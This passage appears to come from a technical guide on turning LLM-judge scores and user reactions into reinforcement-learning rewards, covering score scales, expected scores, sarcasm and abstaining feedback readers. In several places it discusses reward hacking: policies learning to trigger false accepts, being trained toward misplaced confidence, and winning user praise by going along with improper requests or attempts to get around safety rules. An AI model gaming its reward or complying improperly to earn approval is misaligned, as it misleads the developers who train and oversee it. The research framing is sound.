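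Reinforcement learning tests a judge's scores more severely than data selection does, because the rewards drive every update. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. For each item on a rubric, the judge gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties between answers than verdicts did in all eight settings. They also led to better test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge but only three of the eight with the weaker one. Many of the differences were small.

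The stronger judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts when Zhang and colleagues checked both against a majority vote of three larger models. The finer scale seems to have helped because it let the model being trained learn from more groups of answers.

True-or-false verdicts probably did as well as they did because the reward added up several of them. With five equally weighted items, an answer can earn six different rewards. A converter could likewise ask several yes-or-no questions about a comment, such as whether it is favourable overall and whether it mentions a fault, and combine the answers.

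### Range and direction

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured how closely the students' average score for each item matched the models' average. Their measure is 1 when the scores are identical and falls if one group is consistently harsher.

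| Scale | All 150 items | MT-Bench items only |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but 0–10 did best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The MT-Bench result may be due to chance, since there were only 25 items from each source. The low overall result for 0–10 may also be partly due to the student raters, because the six men agreed with one another less on that scale (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904). The six women agreed about equally on both.

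This result doesn't conflict with the finding that a 0–100 scale produces fewer ties than 1–5. Li and colleagues tested the range of the numbers and allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5. Gondara and colleagues mostly tested how many different scores a judge could give.

Unusual scoring ranges cause larger problems. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on thirteen ranges, and the researchers rescaled all the scores to 0–100. The table gives the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on a 0–5 range, averaged over six sets of questions.

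| Range | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9% |
| 0 to 100 | 10% |
| −5 to 5 | 12% |
| 0 to 1 | 16% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 18% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 23% |

It seems safer to ask the judge for a score from 0 to 5 or 0 to 100, and then divide to get a reward from 0 to 1, than to ask for a score from 0 to 1 directly. Developers may be drawn to the direct approach because many training setups use rewards in that range.

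The judge tends to give familiar numbers, which explains some of the worst results. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave exactly 7.0, which becomes 80 after rescaling, in 58.5% of cases. On the 0–5 scale, it had given the maximum in 78.9% of cases. A range from 1.3 to 2.04 caused little trouble because the judge often gave 2.0, which is nearly the maximum.

On the 6.2–7.2 range, telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on maths problems. On open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, probably because it is less clear which answers deserve the maximum. A converter's prompt can be more specific, for example by stating that "perfect" and "couldn't be better" both earn the top score.

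An overlapping team tested whether judges follow the definitions of the scores or the numbers themselves. In Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, seven judges used an ordinary scale and then a reversed one, on which 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst quality. The researchers flipped the reversed scores back before comparing them. Because judges don't always repeat their own scores, each judge also used the ordinary scale twice. These are the results for three judges on a set of article summaries:

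| Judge | Same score on a repeat run | Same score after reversal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |

Without the repeat run, Gemma and GPT-5.4 would look equally good. Reversal reduced agreement more than the repeat run did in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, though some differences were tiny. GPT-5-mini gave a summary the same score again only 80% of the time, so some of the movement between ranges in the previous table is probably ordinary variation too.

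Averaging scores from the original and reversed scales slightly improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. Some of that improvement may not come from the reversal, since averaging any two runs removes some random error. For a converter, the reversed scale may be more useful as an occasional test than as a second call for every comment.

### Crowding on the scale

Judges often use only a small part of the scale. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, gave 12 judges pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had preferred one to the other. The judges scored each answer separately. On a scale from 1 to 10, some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8.

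This crowding produces ties. Llama 3.3 70B gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs on a 1–5 scale and in 27.1% on a 1–10 scale. The finer scale mostly broke the ties correctly. The share of pairs in the right order rose from 50.1% to 61.2%, while the share in the wrong order rose by about 4 percentage points.

Model judges sometimes give far fewer high scores than people do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with human raters on essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. They also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. On a set of essays by English learners, people put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while Jev and three LLM judges each put at most 4.2% there.

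Jev and the three LLM judges also scored lower than people on average in six of the seven sets with graded criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, but they did not test this. GPT-5-mini often gave the maximum score on a 0–5 scale, which is another reason to doubt that judges simply avoid the ends of a scale. Where scores cluster seems to depend on the material and on how the prompt describes each level.

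A judge that scores every response one point too low does little damage, because a constant offset doesn't change the best policy. (Statistical models of rater severity can estimate the same kind of offset for people.) Crowding scores into a narrow range does more damage because it shrinks the differences between rewards, which in effect strengthens a fixed KL penalty.

GRPO widens the differences between scores again, but it also amplifies random errors. Suppose four equally good answers should all get 8, but the judge gives one of them 7. The advantages are then +0.58 for three answers and −1.73 for the other, so training strongly discourages an answer that is no worse than the rest. Such errors could easily happen, since when Girrbach and colleagues ran each judge ten times with some randomness, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time.

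The survey scores are a useful comparison for a converter's scores. People rated "perfect" at about 9 out of 10, so a model that does the same isn't using too little of the scale. If the model's scores have the right order and relative spacing but too narrow a range, a developer can stretch them. But rescaling can't separate "good" from "very good" if the model gives both an 8.

### Expected scores

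Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Taking only the most likely score discards the rest of that information. The expected score keeps more of it:

$$S=\sum_k k\,p(k)$$

where p(k) is the probability of score k, after dividing by the total probability of all the permitted scores. The following probabilities are invented for two comments that a converter has to score from 1 to 5:

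| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good, mostly" | 0% | 15% | 25% | 45% | 15% | 3.6 |
| "Really good" | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4.3 |

The most likely score is 4 for both comments, but their expected scores differ by 0.7. Expected scores can therefore separate comments that would otherwise tie, even on a coarse scale. Gondara and colleagues note that their results on ties apply only to judges that return the most likely verdict.

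*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses expected scores to make judges more consistent. A judge sometimes gives one answer a higher score but picks the other when comparing the two directly. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, ordinary 1–5 scores conflicted with direct comparisons in 23.32% of pairs. TrustJudge has the judge score out of 100 and averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which reduced conflicts to 14.89%. G-Eval, an older method that also weights scores by probability, reached 15.77%, so most of the improvement came from the weighting.

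Part of the improvement follows from how Wang and colleagues define a conflict. They count a pair as conflicting if the two scores are equal but the judge prefers one answer, and expected scores are rarely exactly equal. The published formula also applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, although the text refers to logits, the raw values from which a model calculates its probabilities. Taken literally, the formula would change probabilities of 90% and 10% for two scores to 69% and 31%. Dividing by the total, as above, avoids this problem.

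Wang and colleagues also used the scores to choose preferred answers for training with Direct Preference Optimization. Choosing answers by expected scores on a 100-point scale, rather than ordinary 5-point scores, raised one model's win rate on a standard set of questions from 20.93% to 24.16% and another's from 15.09% to 18.76%. Correcting for answer length reduced the gains to 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points, so longer answers may account for much of the difference.

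Expected scores don't work with every judge. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often each judge scored the preferred answer higher, breaking ties at random for the written scores. These are averages over ten benchmarks:

| Judge | Written score from 1 to 10 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% |
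| Prometheus | 66% | 0% |

Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, failed completely because it did not follow the instruction to reply with only a number. For the top three judges, expected scores ordered pairs better than written scores did, but the two correlated about equally well with human and GPT-4 ratings. Expected scores seem to help mainly by breaking ties correctly more often than chance.

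Girrbach and colleagues trained a linear probe for judges whose probabilities are unreliable. The probe is a simple model that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations, and it reached 78% with Qwen3 14B and 73% with Prometheus. Training a probe requires examples of better and worse answers, and a converter would presumably need comments with known scores.

Rao and Callison-Burch also found mixed results. On four of the seven sets with graded criteria, Jev was significantly more accurate when they rounded its expected level than when they took its most likely answer, and it was never significantly worse. Decider, a similar model from another company, was significantly better with expected levels on two sets and worse on two others.

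An expected score can also be misleading when a comment has two very different readings. If a model assigns equal probability to scores of 1 and 5 for "Great, wrong again", the expected score is 3, which is wrong on either reading. Storing the spread of the scores along with the expected score lets a person find and review such comments. The spread measures the model's uncertainty, not the commenter's, so it can be small for "I think it's wrong" even though the commenter is expressing doubt.

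If a provider doesn't return token probabilities, a developer can ask for the score several times and average the results. With the probabilities given above for "Good, mostly", the average of ten runs would have a standard error of about 0.29.

Averaging several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on Jev's most confident errors in the graded sets, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Taking the median of several judges never clearly improved on the best single judge. If three converters all read a comment as praise, that is much weaker evidence than three independent readings would be.

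### From the judge's explanation to its score

Developers often ask a judge to explain its score, partly so that people can check the score. This only works if the explanation matches the score. Zhang and colleagues had a larger model check whether each critique supported its verdict. True-or-false verdicts matched their critiques more often than 0–10 ratings did in seven of eight settings. This makes sense because a critique that mentions one serious fault clearly supports "false" but could support either a 3 or a 5.

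When the judge gave its verdict before its critique, the two matched more often in seven of eight settings, and this order led to the best-trained model in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict if the critique comes first. But a judge that has already given its verdict can write a critique to fit, so a match is weaker evidence that the verdict was right. Verdict-first judges also approved more answers, including more that they should have rejected. A converter with the same tendency would turn more complaints into positive rewards.

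Writing the explanation first probably also makes expected scores less useful. Once a judge has written "so this deserves a 4", nearly all the probability will be on 4.

A consistency audit won't catch a judge whose explanation and score are wrong in the same way. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), language models graded 224 real exam answers by high-school students, analysing each solution before scoring it. The best model matched a human expert's score exactly 37.9% of the time, while a second human marker matched the expert's score on 82% of a sample of 50 answers.

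Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points. In 26 of them, the two disagreed about how many points to deduct for an error, and Gemini often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting.

A large part of grading is deciding how much an error should lower the score. The person who wrote the comment has often decided this already, so a converter should take the severity from words like "slightly wrong" or "useless" and not reassess it. One way to encourage this is to have the model copy out the phrase that expresses the opinion and match it to the closest phrase in a table of phrases scored by people. The number then comes from the table, which avoids the model's tendency to choose multiples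 of five. Mistakes are also easier to find, because a developer can see whether the model chose the wrong phrase or the table has the wrong score. The method works less well for comments with no clear opinion phrase, such as "I had to rewrite half of it".

### Hedges inside the answer

The answer may contain hedges too, and these can affect a judge's score. In 2024, Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called EMBER (*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*). They added expressions of certainty or doubt to answers and checked whether judges' verdicts changed. The added wording affected every judge they tested, including GPT-4o. The judges tended to mark answers down for either kind of wording, and more strongly for doubt.

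Some penalty for doubt is reasonable, because a correct answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" is less useful than the same answer without the hedge. But a hedge makes a wrong answer less harmful, so a judge that also marks down wrong answers for hedging is rewarding misplaced confidence. Training on such scores would teach the policy to sound certain whether or not it is right. The models in the experiment are now old, so the result is a reason to test a current judge but doesn't show how one would score hedged answers.

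A converter that sees the answer could also confuse the answer's hedges with the commenter's. A developer can test for this by attaching "That's correct, thanks" to a hedged and an unhedged version of the same answer. The comment expresses the same opinion both times, so it should get the same score.

### Testing a judge with paired comments

A developer can test a converter more directly with pairs of comments that differ by one intensifier or hedge. The expected changes for "very" in this table come from the YouGov survey:

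| Original comment | Changed comment | Expected change on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is good. | The summary is very good. | up by about 1.0 |
| The summary is bad. | The summary is very bad. | down by about 0.8 |
| The summary is wrong. | The summary is somewhat wrong. | up, but still unfavourable |
| The summary is wrong. | I think the summary is wrong. | none, but a lower weight may be appropriate |
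| The summary is wrong. | This summary is wrong. | none |

The last pair is a control, which shows how much the score moves when the wording changes but the opinion doesn't. Each comment with an intensifier also needs a version without it, which Tabach's experiment lacked.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take real comments from the feedback log and edit one word or phrase in each, so that the test covers the kinds of comment the converter will see.
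2. Write down the expected direction of each change before running the test.
3. Score the two versions in separate conversations, with the same prompt, answer and settings. If the model sees both versions together, it may exaggerate the difference or force the scores to match.
4. Score each version several times, to measure how much the model varies when nothing changes.
5. Count how often the score moves in the expected direction, stays the same or moves the wrong way, and compare the average change with the survey's.

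The repeat runs are essential because the expected changes are small. Suppose the model's scores for the same comment have a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between two single scores then has a standard error of 1.13, which is larger than the expected effect of "very" on "good". With ten runs of each version, the standard error falls to 0.36, and a change of 1.0 is easy to detect. But more runs of one pair only show how the model treats that pair, so it is better to test many different comments than to repeat a few many times.

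For pairs that should get the same score, a developer can use the method from the experiment with reversed scales. Suppose "The summary is wrong" gets the same score on two runs 90% of the time, and so does "I think the summary is wrong", but the two comments' scores match each other only 70% of the time. The hedge then lowers agreement by about 20 percentage points. The model is treating the commenter's doubt as a sign of a smaller fault, and the developer could ask it to report the size of the fault and the commenter's certainty separately.

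If "good" and "very good" usually tie, a developer can first try expected scores or a finer scale. If "very" moves the score the wrong way, or "somewhat wrong" is scored as praise, the model has misread the comment, and a finer scale won't help. Developers can also run the same pairs through a word list or a small model trained to read user reactions, to compare the converters directly. The pairs are worth rerunning occasionally, because a provider can update a model without changing its name.

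## Telling a verdict from thanks, sarcasm and silence

Users often react to an answer without giving a plain opinion of it. One user thanks the chatbot for trying and leaves, another writes "Great, wrong again", and many just type their next request. A converter that must always return a number will score all of these. The most harmful mistake is a false accept, in which the converter scores an unfavourable or unclear reaction as approval. A developer can reduce false accepts by letting the converter abstain, or return no score, when a reaction isn't a clear verdict.

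### Wrong polarity and wrong size

Suppose approval scores +1 and disapproval −1, so good and bad answers differ by 2 on average. If a converter halves every score, the difference falls to 1. If it instead flips the sign of a random fraction e of the scores, the difference becomes 2(1 − 2e), so flipping a quarter of them reduces the difference as much as halving them all. If it flips more than half, the difference turns negative and training favours the bad answers, which halving the scores can't cause. Sign errors are relatively worse under GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes the halving but doesn't correct the flipped signs.

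Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this for GRPO with rewards of 1 and 0. They define J as the share of good answers that earn a 1 minus the share of bad answers that earn a 1. If p is the policy's probability of giving a bad answer, then on average

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above zero, bad answers die out, and a smaller J only makes this take longer. When J is below zero, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards for Python programming tasks, and the policy's accuracy did change direction at about J = 0.

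Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average test score a policy reached on programming tasks was 0.892 with 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction and 0.869 with 30% wrong in each direction, though nearly all of these results come from single runs. Tolerance varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which reversing the rewards on 40% of maths questions lowered a Qwen model's accuracy by less than four points, while reversing 30% made a Llama model collapse.

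Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but false accepts that the policy can learn to trigger can stop or reverse learning, even if they are rare at first. Mistaking thanks for approval is a false accept of this kind, because it happens whenever a user is polite, and a policy can learn what makes users polite.

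### Sarcasm depends on the outcome

"Great, wrong again" is fairly easy to recognize as sarcasm, since "wrong" contradicts "great". Some sarcasm contains no such clue. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) includes "Thank you for the advice; it's exactly what I needed" in a list of sarcastic test sentences, but a satisfied user could write the same words. A reader has to know whether the advice worked to tell the two apart.

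Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, turn this idea into a rule. A remark is a candidate for sarcasm if

$$\operatorname{sgn}\big(M(u)\big)\neq\operatorname{sgn}\big(E(C)\big)$$

where M(u) is how favourable the words of remark u are, C is the situation, and E(C) is how favourably most people would judge that situation. Both run from −1 to 1. A language model estimates each value separately, along with a score for how likely the speaker is to intend sarcasm, and a simple statistical model combines them. Across three sets of forum posts and tweets, this was right 75.0% of the time on average, compared with 73.1% when the same language model just answered the question directly.

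The system received only the remark, so the language model had to generate a likely situation. This failed on the sarcastic remark "A truly charming publication". The model gave the wording a score of 0.8, then generated a situation that also deserved 0.8, so the system detected no mismatch between them. A developer who collects feedback has more context, because the log contains the real request and answer and sometimes a result, such as a failed test.

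A converter given this information may start to grade the answer itself. One compromise is to use the outcome only to detect when it conflicts with the user's words. If "Perfect, thanks" follows a program that failed its tests, the converter abstains instead of treating the comment as sarcasm, because the user may have meant it and not yet run the program.

The most detailed recent results on sarcasm come from Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Sarc7*. They sorted 690 lines of television dialogue into seven types of sarcasm and a "not sarcastic" group, then tested five language models on the same task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, at 57%. The table shows how often it chose the right label when it reasoned step by step and when it first named the emotions involved. The last column shows results for a person who labelled the lines independently.

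| Type | Description | Step by step | Emotions first | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brooding | frustration behind good manners | 6% | 9% | 39% |
| polite | insincere compliments | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| manic | chaotic enthusiasm | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| obnoxious | open rudeness | 25% | 39% | 67% |
| raging | exaggerated anger | 25% | 42% | 71% |
| self-deprecating | mocking oneself | 26% | 35% | 87% |
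| deadpan | flat delivery | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| not sarcastic | | 91% | 66% | 95% |

Some of these errors, such as confusing manic sarcasm with raging sarcasm, wouldn't matter for conversion. But in uncertain cases the models often answered "not sarcastic" or "deadpan", and a "not sarcastic" label would turn a sarcastic complaint into praise. The types closest to ordinary politeness were among the hardest for the person too.

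Prompting the model to name emotions first helped it detect most types of sarcasm, but also made it flag more sincere remarks as sarcastic. At these rates, if 95 of 100 favourable comments are sincere, the step-by-step prompt would wrongly flag about 8 of them and the emotion prompt about 32. Which prompt is better depends on how much worse it is to accept a sarcastic comment as praise than to discard a sincere one.

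Other studies also found that models have trouble recognizing sarcasm. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble judging sarcastic remarks phrased politely. *MuVaC* (2026) reports that several open models without special training did poorly on spoken dialogue, and suggests that the missing tone of voice is the cause. Text can also signal tone, but a model has to know the signals. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), Nigerian speakers can mark sarcasm by switching from Standard English to Pidgin, a signal that English-only tests don't cover.

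Current models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and probably recognise more sarcasm, but they still can't recover an outcome that is missing from the text.

### A reader that can abstain

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, learn from user reactions day after day. The model attempted 30 shopping requests a day in WebShop, a simulated online store, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained overnight to imitate them. Kongsilp measured progress on 50 separate requests, scoring from 0 to 100 how well the purchases matched each request.

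When the model's attempts were judged by their true outcomes, its score rose from about 13 to 63 in two weeks. This is the upper bound, because a deployed system usually doesn't know the true outcome. When the model judged its own attempts, it reached 55 after a week and then fell to 27. Letting it see the user's words as well didn't prevent the decline, and five runs of this setup that lasted a year ended at an average of 5.

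Kongsilp's alternative was a separate reader, another small model whose weights stayed fixed throughout. It saw the request, the user's words and the type of move the user made next, such as repeating the request or leaving. It never saw the attempt, so it couldn't grade it. The reader could respond in five ways:

- **100:** the user got just what they wanted
- **80:** the result would do, or the user went on to build on it
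- **20:** the result failed on one point of the request
- **0:** the whole result was wrong
- **unclear:** the reaction contained no verdict

The reader could not give a score between 20 and 80, so it had to judge the reaction favourable or unfavourable, or abstain. It also abstained when it gave its own answer a probability below a threshold. The model learned from attempts scored 100 at full weight and from attempts scored 80 at half weight. After a score of 20 or 0, the model tried the request again, and it learned from the retry if the reader judged the user's reaction to the new attempt favourable. It learned nothing from an unclear reaction.

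Developers who use GRPO need to keep "unclear" separate from a score of zero. Suppose one of four answers to a prompt gets praise, scored as +1, and the other three get no reaction. If silence counts as 0, the advantages are +1.73 for the praised answer and −0.58 for each of the others, so training discourages three answers that nobody criticised. If the one comment is a complaint instead, each answer without a reaction gets an advantage of +0.58. It is safer to leave unclear reactions out of the group, even though some groups will then be too small to use.

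### Three versions of the reader

Kongsilp built the first version of the reader from about 45,500 reactions, mostly from real chatbot conversations that already had satisfaction labels. The set contained few polite expressions of disappointment, and this version treated warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise.

For the second version, a larger teacher model, Qwen3-32B, labelled about 111,000 reactions from six public datasets and wrote 4,728 difficult ones, including sarcasm and polite complaints. Kongsilp trained the reader to match the teacher's probabilities for the five answers, then set the confidence threshold so that the reader would accept at most 3% of the reactions the teacher labelled unfavourable. To test the reader on unfamiliar material, Kongsilp retrained it nine times, leaving out one type of task each time. The false-accept rate on the omitted type ranged from 0.5%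 to 8.1% and was highest for booking and ordering, the type most like shopping.

The second version still scored every reaction. "Thank you for trying" contains no complaint, so it could easily score as approval. In the third version, the reader first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging, grudging acceptance and silence don't count as clear verdicts. The table shows how the versions treat some typical reactions. The first column of scores gives the first version's actual output, and the other two mostly follow the teacher's labelling guides.

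| Reaction | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "Ok, that works" | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| "I guess that'll do" | 100 | unclear | unclear |
| "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" | 100 | often approval | unclear |
| next request, with no comment | 80 or unclear | 80, but mostly unclear in use | unclear |
| "I said size 9" | 20 | 20 | 20 |

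Treating hedged reactions as unclear is stricter than giving them less weight. It discards some information, such as "I think that's right", but leads to fewer false accepts.

The teacher was unreliable on hard cases. When it labelled reactions it had written itself, it marked about half of the polite complaints, half of the sarcastic remarks and 16% of the warm thanks for a failed attempt as approval. Some of these reactions may have been poor examples of their intended category. Even so, a converter trained on a larger model's labels can also learn that model's mistakes, so a developer should have people check the difficult categories.

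Kongsilp compared the last two versions on the same 2,622 reactions from earlier runs. The second version classified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, and the third classified 1.0% that way. The third also recognised fewer plain acceptances such as "Ok, that works", at 59%, down from 70%.

### What the model learned from each reader

Kongsilp tested the first version with simulated users who reacted plainly to the outcome. The simulated users for the other two versions were more realistic and could give up politely, reply vaguely or move on without a word. Each version had five runs.

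| Reader | Users | Scores after 14 days | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| version 1 | plain | 39.7 on average | 62.0 |
| version 2 | realistic | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0–3 in three | 62.0 |
| version 3 | realistic | 53–60 in four runs, 0 in one | 62.8 |

Three runs collapsed with the second version, all after the first night. Each had learned from one to three polite give-ups that the reader had accepted. In one case the model had bought nothing, the user thanked it warmly and left, and the reader gave the attempt 100. The third version's only collapse also began with a single give-up on the first night.

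The task made such collapses easy. Before training, the model completed a purchase on only 19% of the test requests. Training with true outcomes as the judge raised this to 99%, but the purchases didn't get better. The model mainly had to learn to press "Buy Now", and attempts that ended in a polite give-up taught it not to. It might not lose a skill with more parts so quickly.

Kongsilp extended the runs with the third version to 60 days. The four successful runs fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, while the upper bound stayed near 62. False accepts don't obviously explain the decline, since only 2–10% of the attempts the model learned from were failures. But the reader accepted so few attempts that the model learned from about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 when true outcomes were used instead. Having so few examples may have caused the decline, although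 runs with the first version had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp leaves the question open and proposes settling it by limiting the model to learning from two attempts a day when true outcomes are used.

### How a low error rate produces many wrong lessons

The effect of a 3% false-accept rate depends on how often the policy succeeds. On a held-out set, the reader's third version accepted 44% of the reactions that the teacher considered favourable, with a threshold that kept false accepts at 3%. If it also accepted 44% of successes and 3% of failures, out of 100 attempts with 20 successes, it would accept 8.8 successes and 2.4 failures. Failures would make up 2.4 of the 11.2 lessons, or about 21%.

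| Successes in 100 attempts | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 21% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.85 | 56% |

A weak policy therefore gets worse lessons from the same reader, and if those lessons weaken it further, the next ones are worse still.

On average, the lessons in the middle row are still useful. Successes make up 79% of them but only 20% of the attempts, so a policy that imitated them perfectly would improve a great deal. But a small set of lessons can differ a lot from the average. On a day with 30 attempts and 24 failures, the chance of accepting at least one failure is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. If there are only a few lessons that night, one failure can make up a large part of the training.

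The first nights of Kongsilp's runs fit this explanation. In seven of the 20 two-week runs with a reader, the model learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and in that run the model never learned from anything. This suggests collecting more accepted attempts before the first update and checking them by hand. Waiting without checking isn't enough, since two of five runs with the second version still collapsed when Kongsilp made the model wait for five new lessons before training.

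### When users can't see the result

The simulated shoppers always knew whether a purchase was right. To see what happens when users don't, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Gemini 3 Flash, another company's model, played the customer. The third version of the reader judged how each conversation ended. The 0.6-billion-parameter model and a 1.7-billion-parameter model each learned from the accepted conversations for 30 days.

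In 80% of the accepted conversations, the agent had failed. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, the agent didn't complete the task, and the customer thanked it anyway. The reader scored this conversation 100, with a confidence of 0.99. It correctly recognized that the customer was sincerely satisfied, but the customer was wrong about what the agent had done.

Before any learning, the reader accepted 50% of the successful retail conversations and 6% of the failed ones, compared with 6% and 30% for airline conversations. The difference between the two rates, which Rad and colleagues call J, was +0.44 for retail and −0.24 for airlines, so thanks were evidence of failure in the airline tasks. One reason may be that some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and customers rarely thank an agent for refusing. These estimates rest on only 34 acceptances in total,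 but they are consistent with the fall in the larger model's success rate on airline tasks from 25% to 2%.

The model's success rate over all tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Misplaced thanks explain at most part of that decline, because the same model fell to 13% when it learned only from true successes. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks, and the model got worse at the other kinds. With three runs per judge, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The airline result is clearer, since all three runs with true outcomes ended at 35%.

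The study is also limited because every user was simulated, both models were very small, and most comparisons rest on three to five runs. Kongsilp designed the third version after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide includes an example almost identical to a give-up that caused one of the collapses, so the drop from 15.8% to 1.0% was measured partly on familiar material. The customer-service experiment doesn't have this problem, but it shows that reading reactions better cannot supply what the user didn't know.

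### What reactions can tell a model

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives evidence against ignoring users and having a strong model judge the answers instead, even if users' reactions are this unreliable. The researchers had models revise faulty answers with and without a user's complaint, and a stronger model checked whether each revision fixed the problem. Some answers contained errors that the researchers had planted, with simulated complaints to match, and others came from real chats.

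| Answers | Model revising them | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| real chats | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| real chats | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

On a smaller set of planted errors, telling Qwen3-8B only that its answer was wrong raised its success rate from 49% to 60%.

They then looked at cases where only the revision made using the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked the stronger model which revision was better without showing it the complaint. In the real chats, it chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's, so users had noticed problems that the stronger model missed.

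The figures for real chats are less certain than those for planted errors. When judging whether a real problem was fixed, people agreed only weakly with the model judge (kappa 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with a kappa of 0.81 for planted errors. On planted errors, the judge chose the fixed answer 55% of the time for Gemini's revisions, which is still poor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also kept only complaints, and a filter rejected about half of those because they reflected one user's preferences.

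Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are more pessimistic in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user turn in 109 real conversations and found that complaints were common and praise was rare. In a larger sample, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. Users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests, sometimes as part of an attempt to get around its safety rules. A converter that classified all of this praise correctly could therefore still produce harmful rewards.

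Liu and colleagues also trained two models to favour replies that users had praised and avoid replies that users had complained about. On WildBench, a set of difficult real requests, one model's score fell from 26.0 to between 21 and 24. The other model's score rose from −19.0 to 11.7 when it was trained on one source of conversations, but hardly changed when it was trained on the second source.

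The converter may explain part of this. The language model that Liu and colleagues used correctly classified only 55% of turns in the fully labelled conversations as praise, complaint or neither. Language models also scored the benchmarks, so the blind spot that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found could have hidden some of the benefit. Neither point explains the praise for improper answers.

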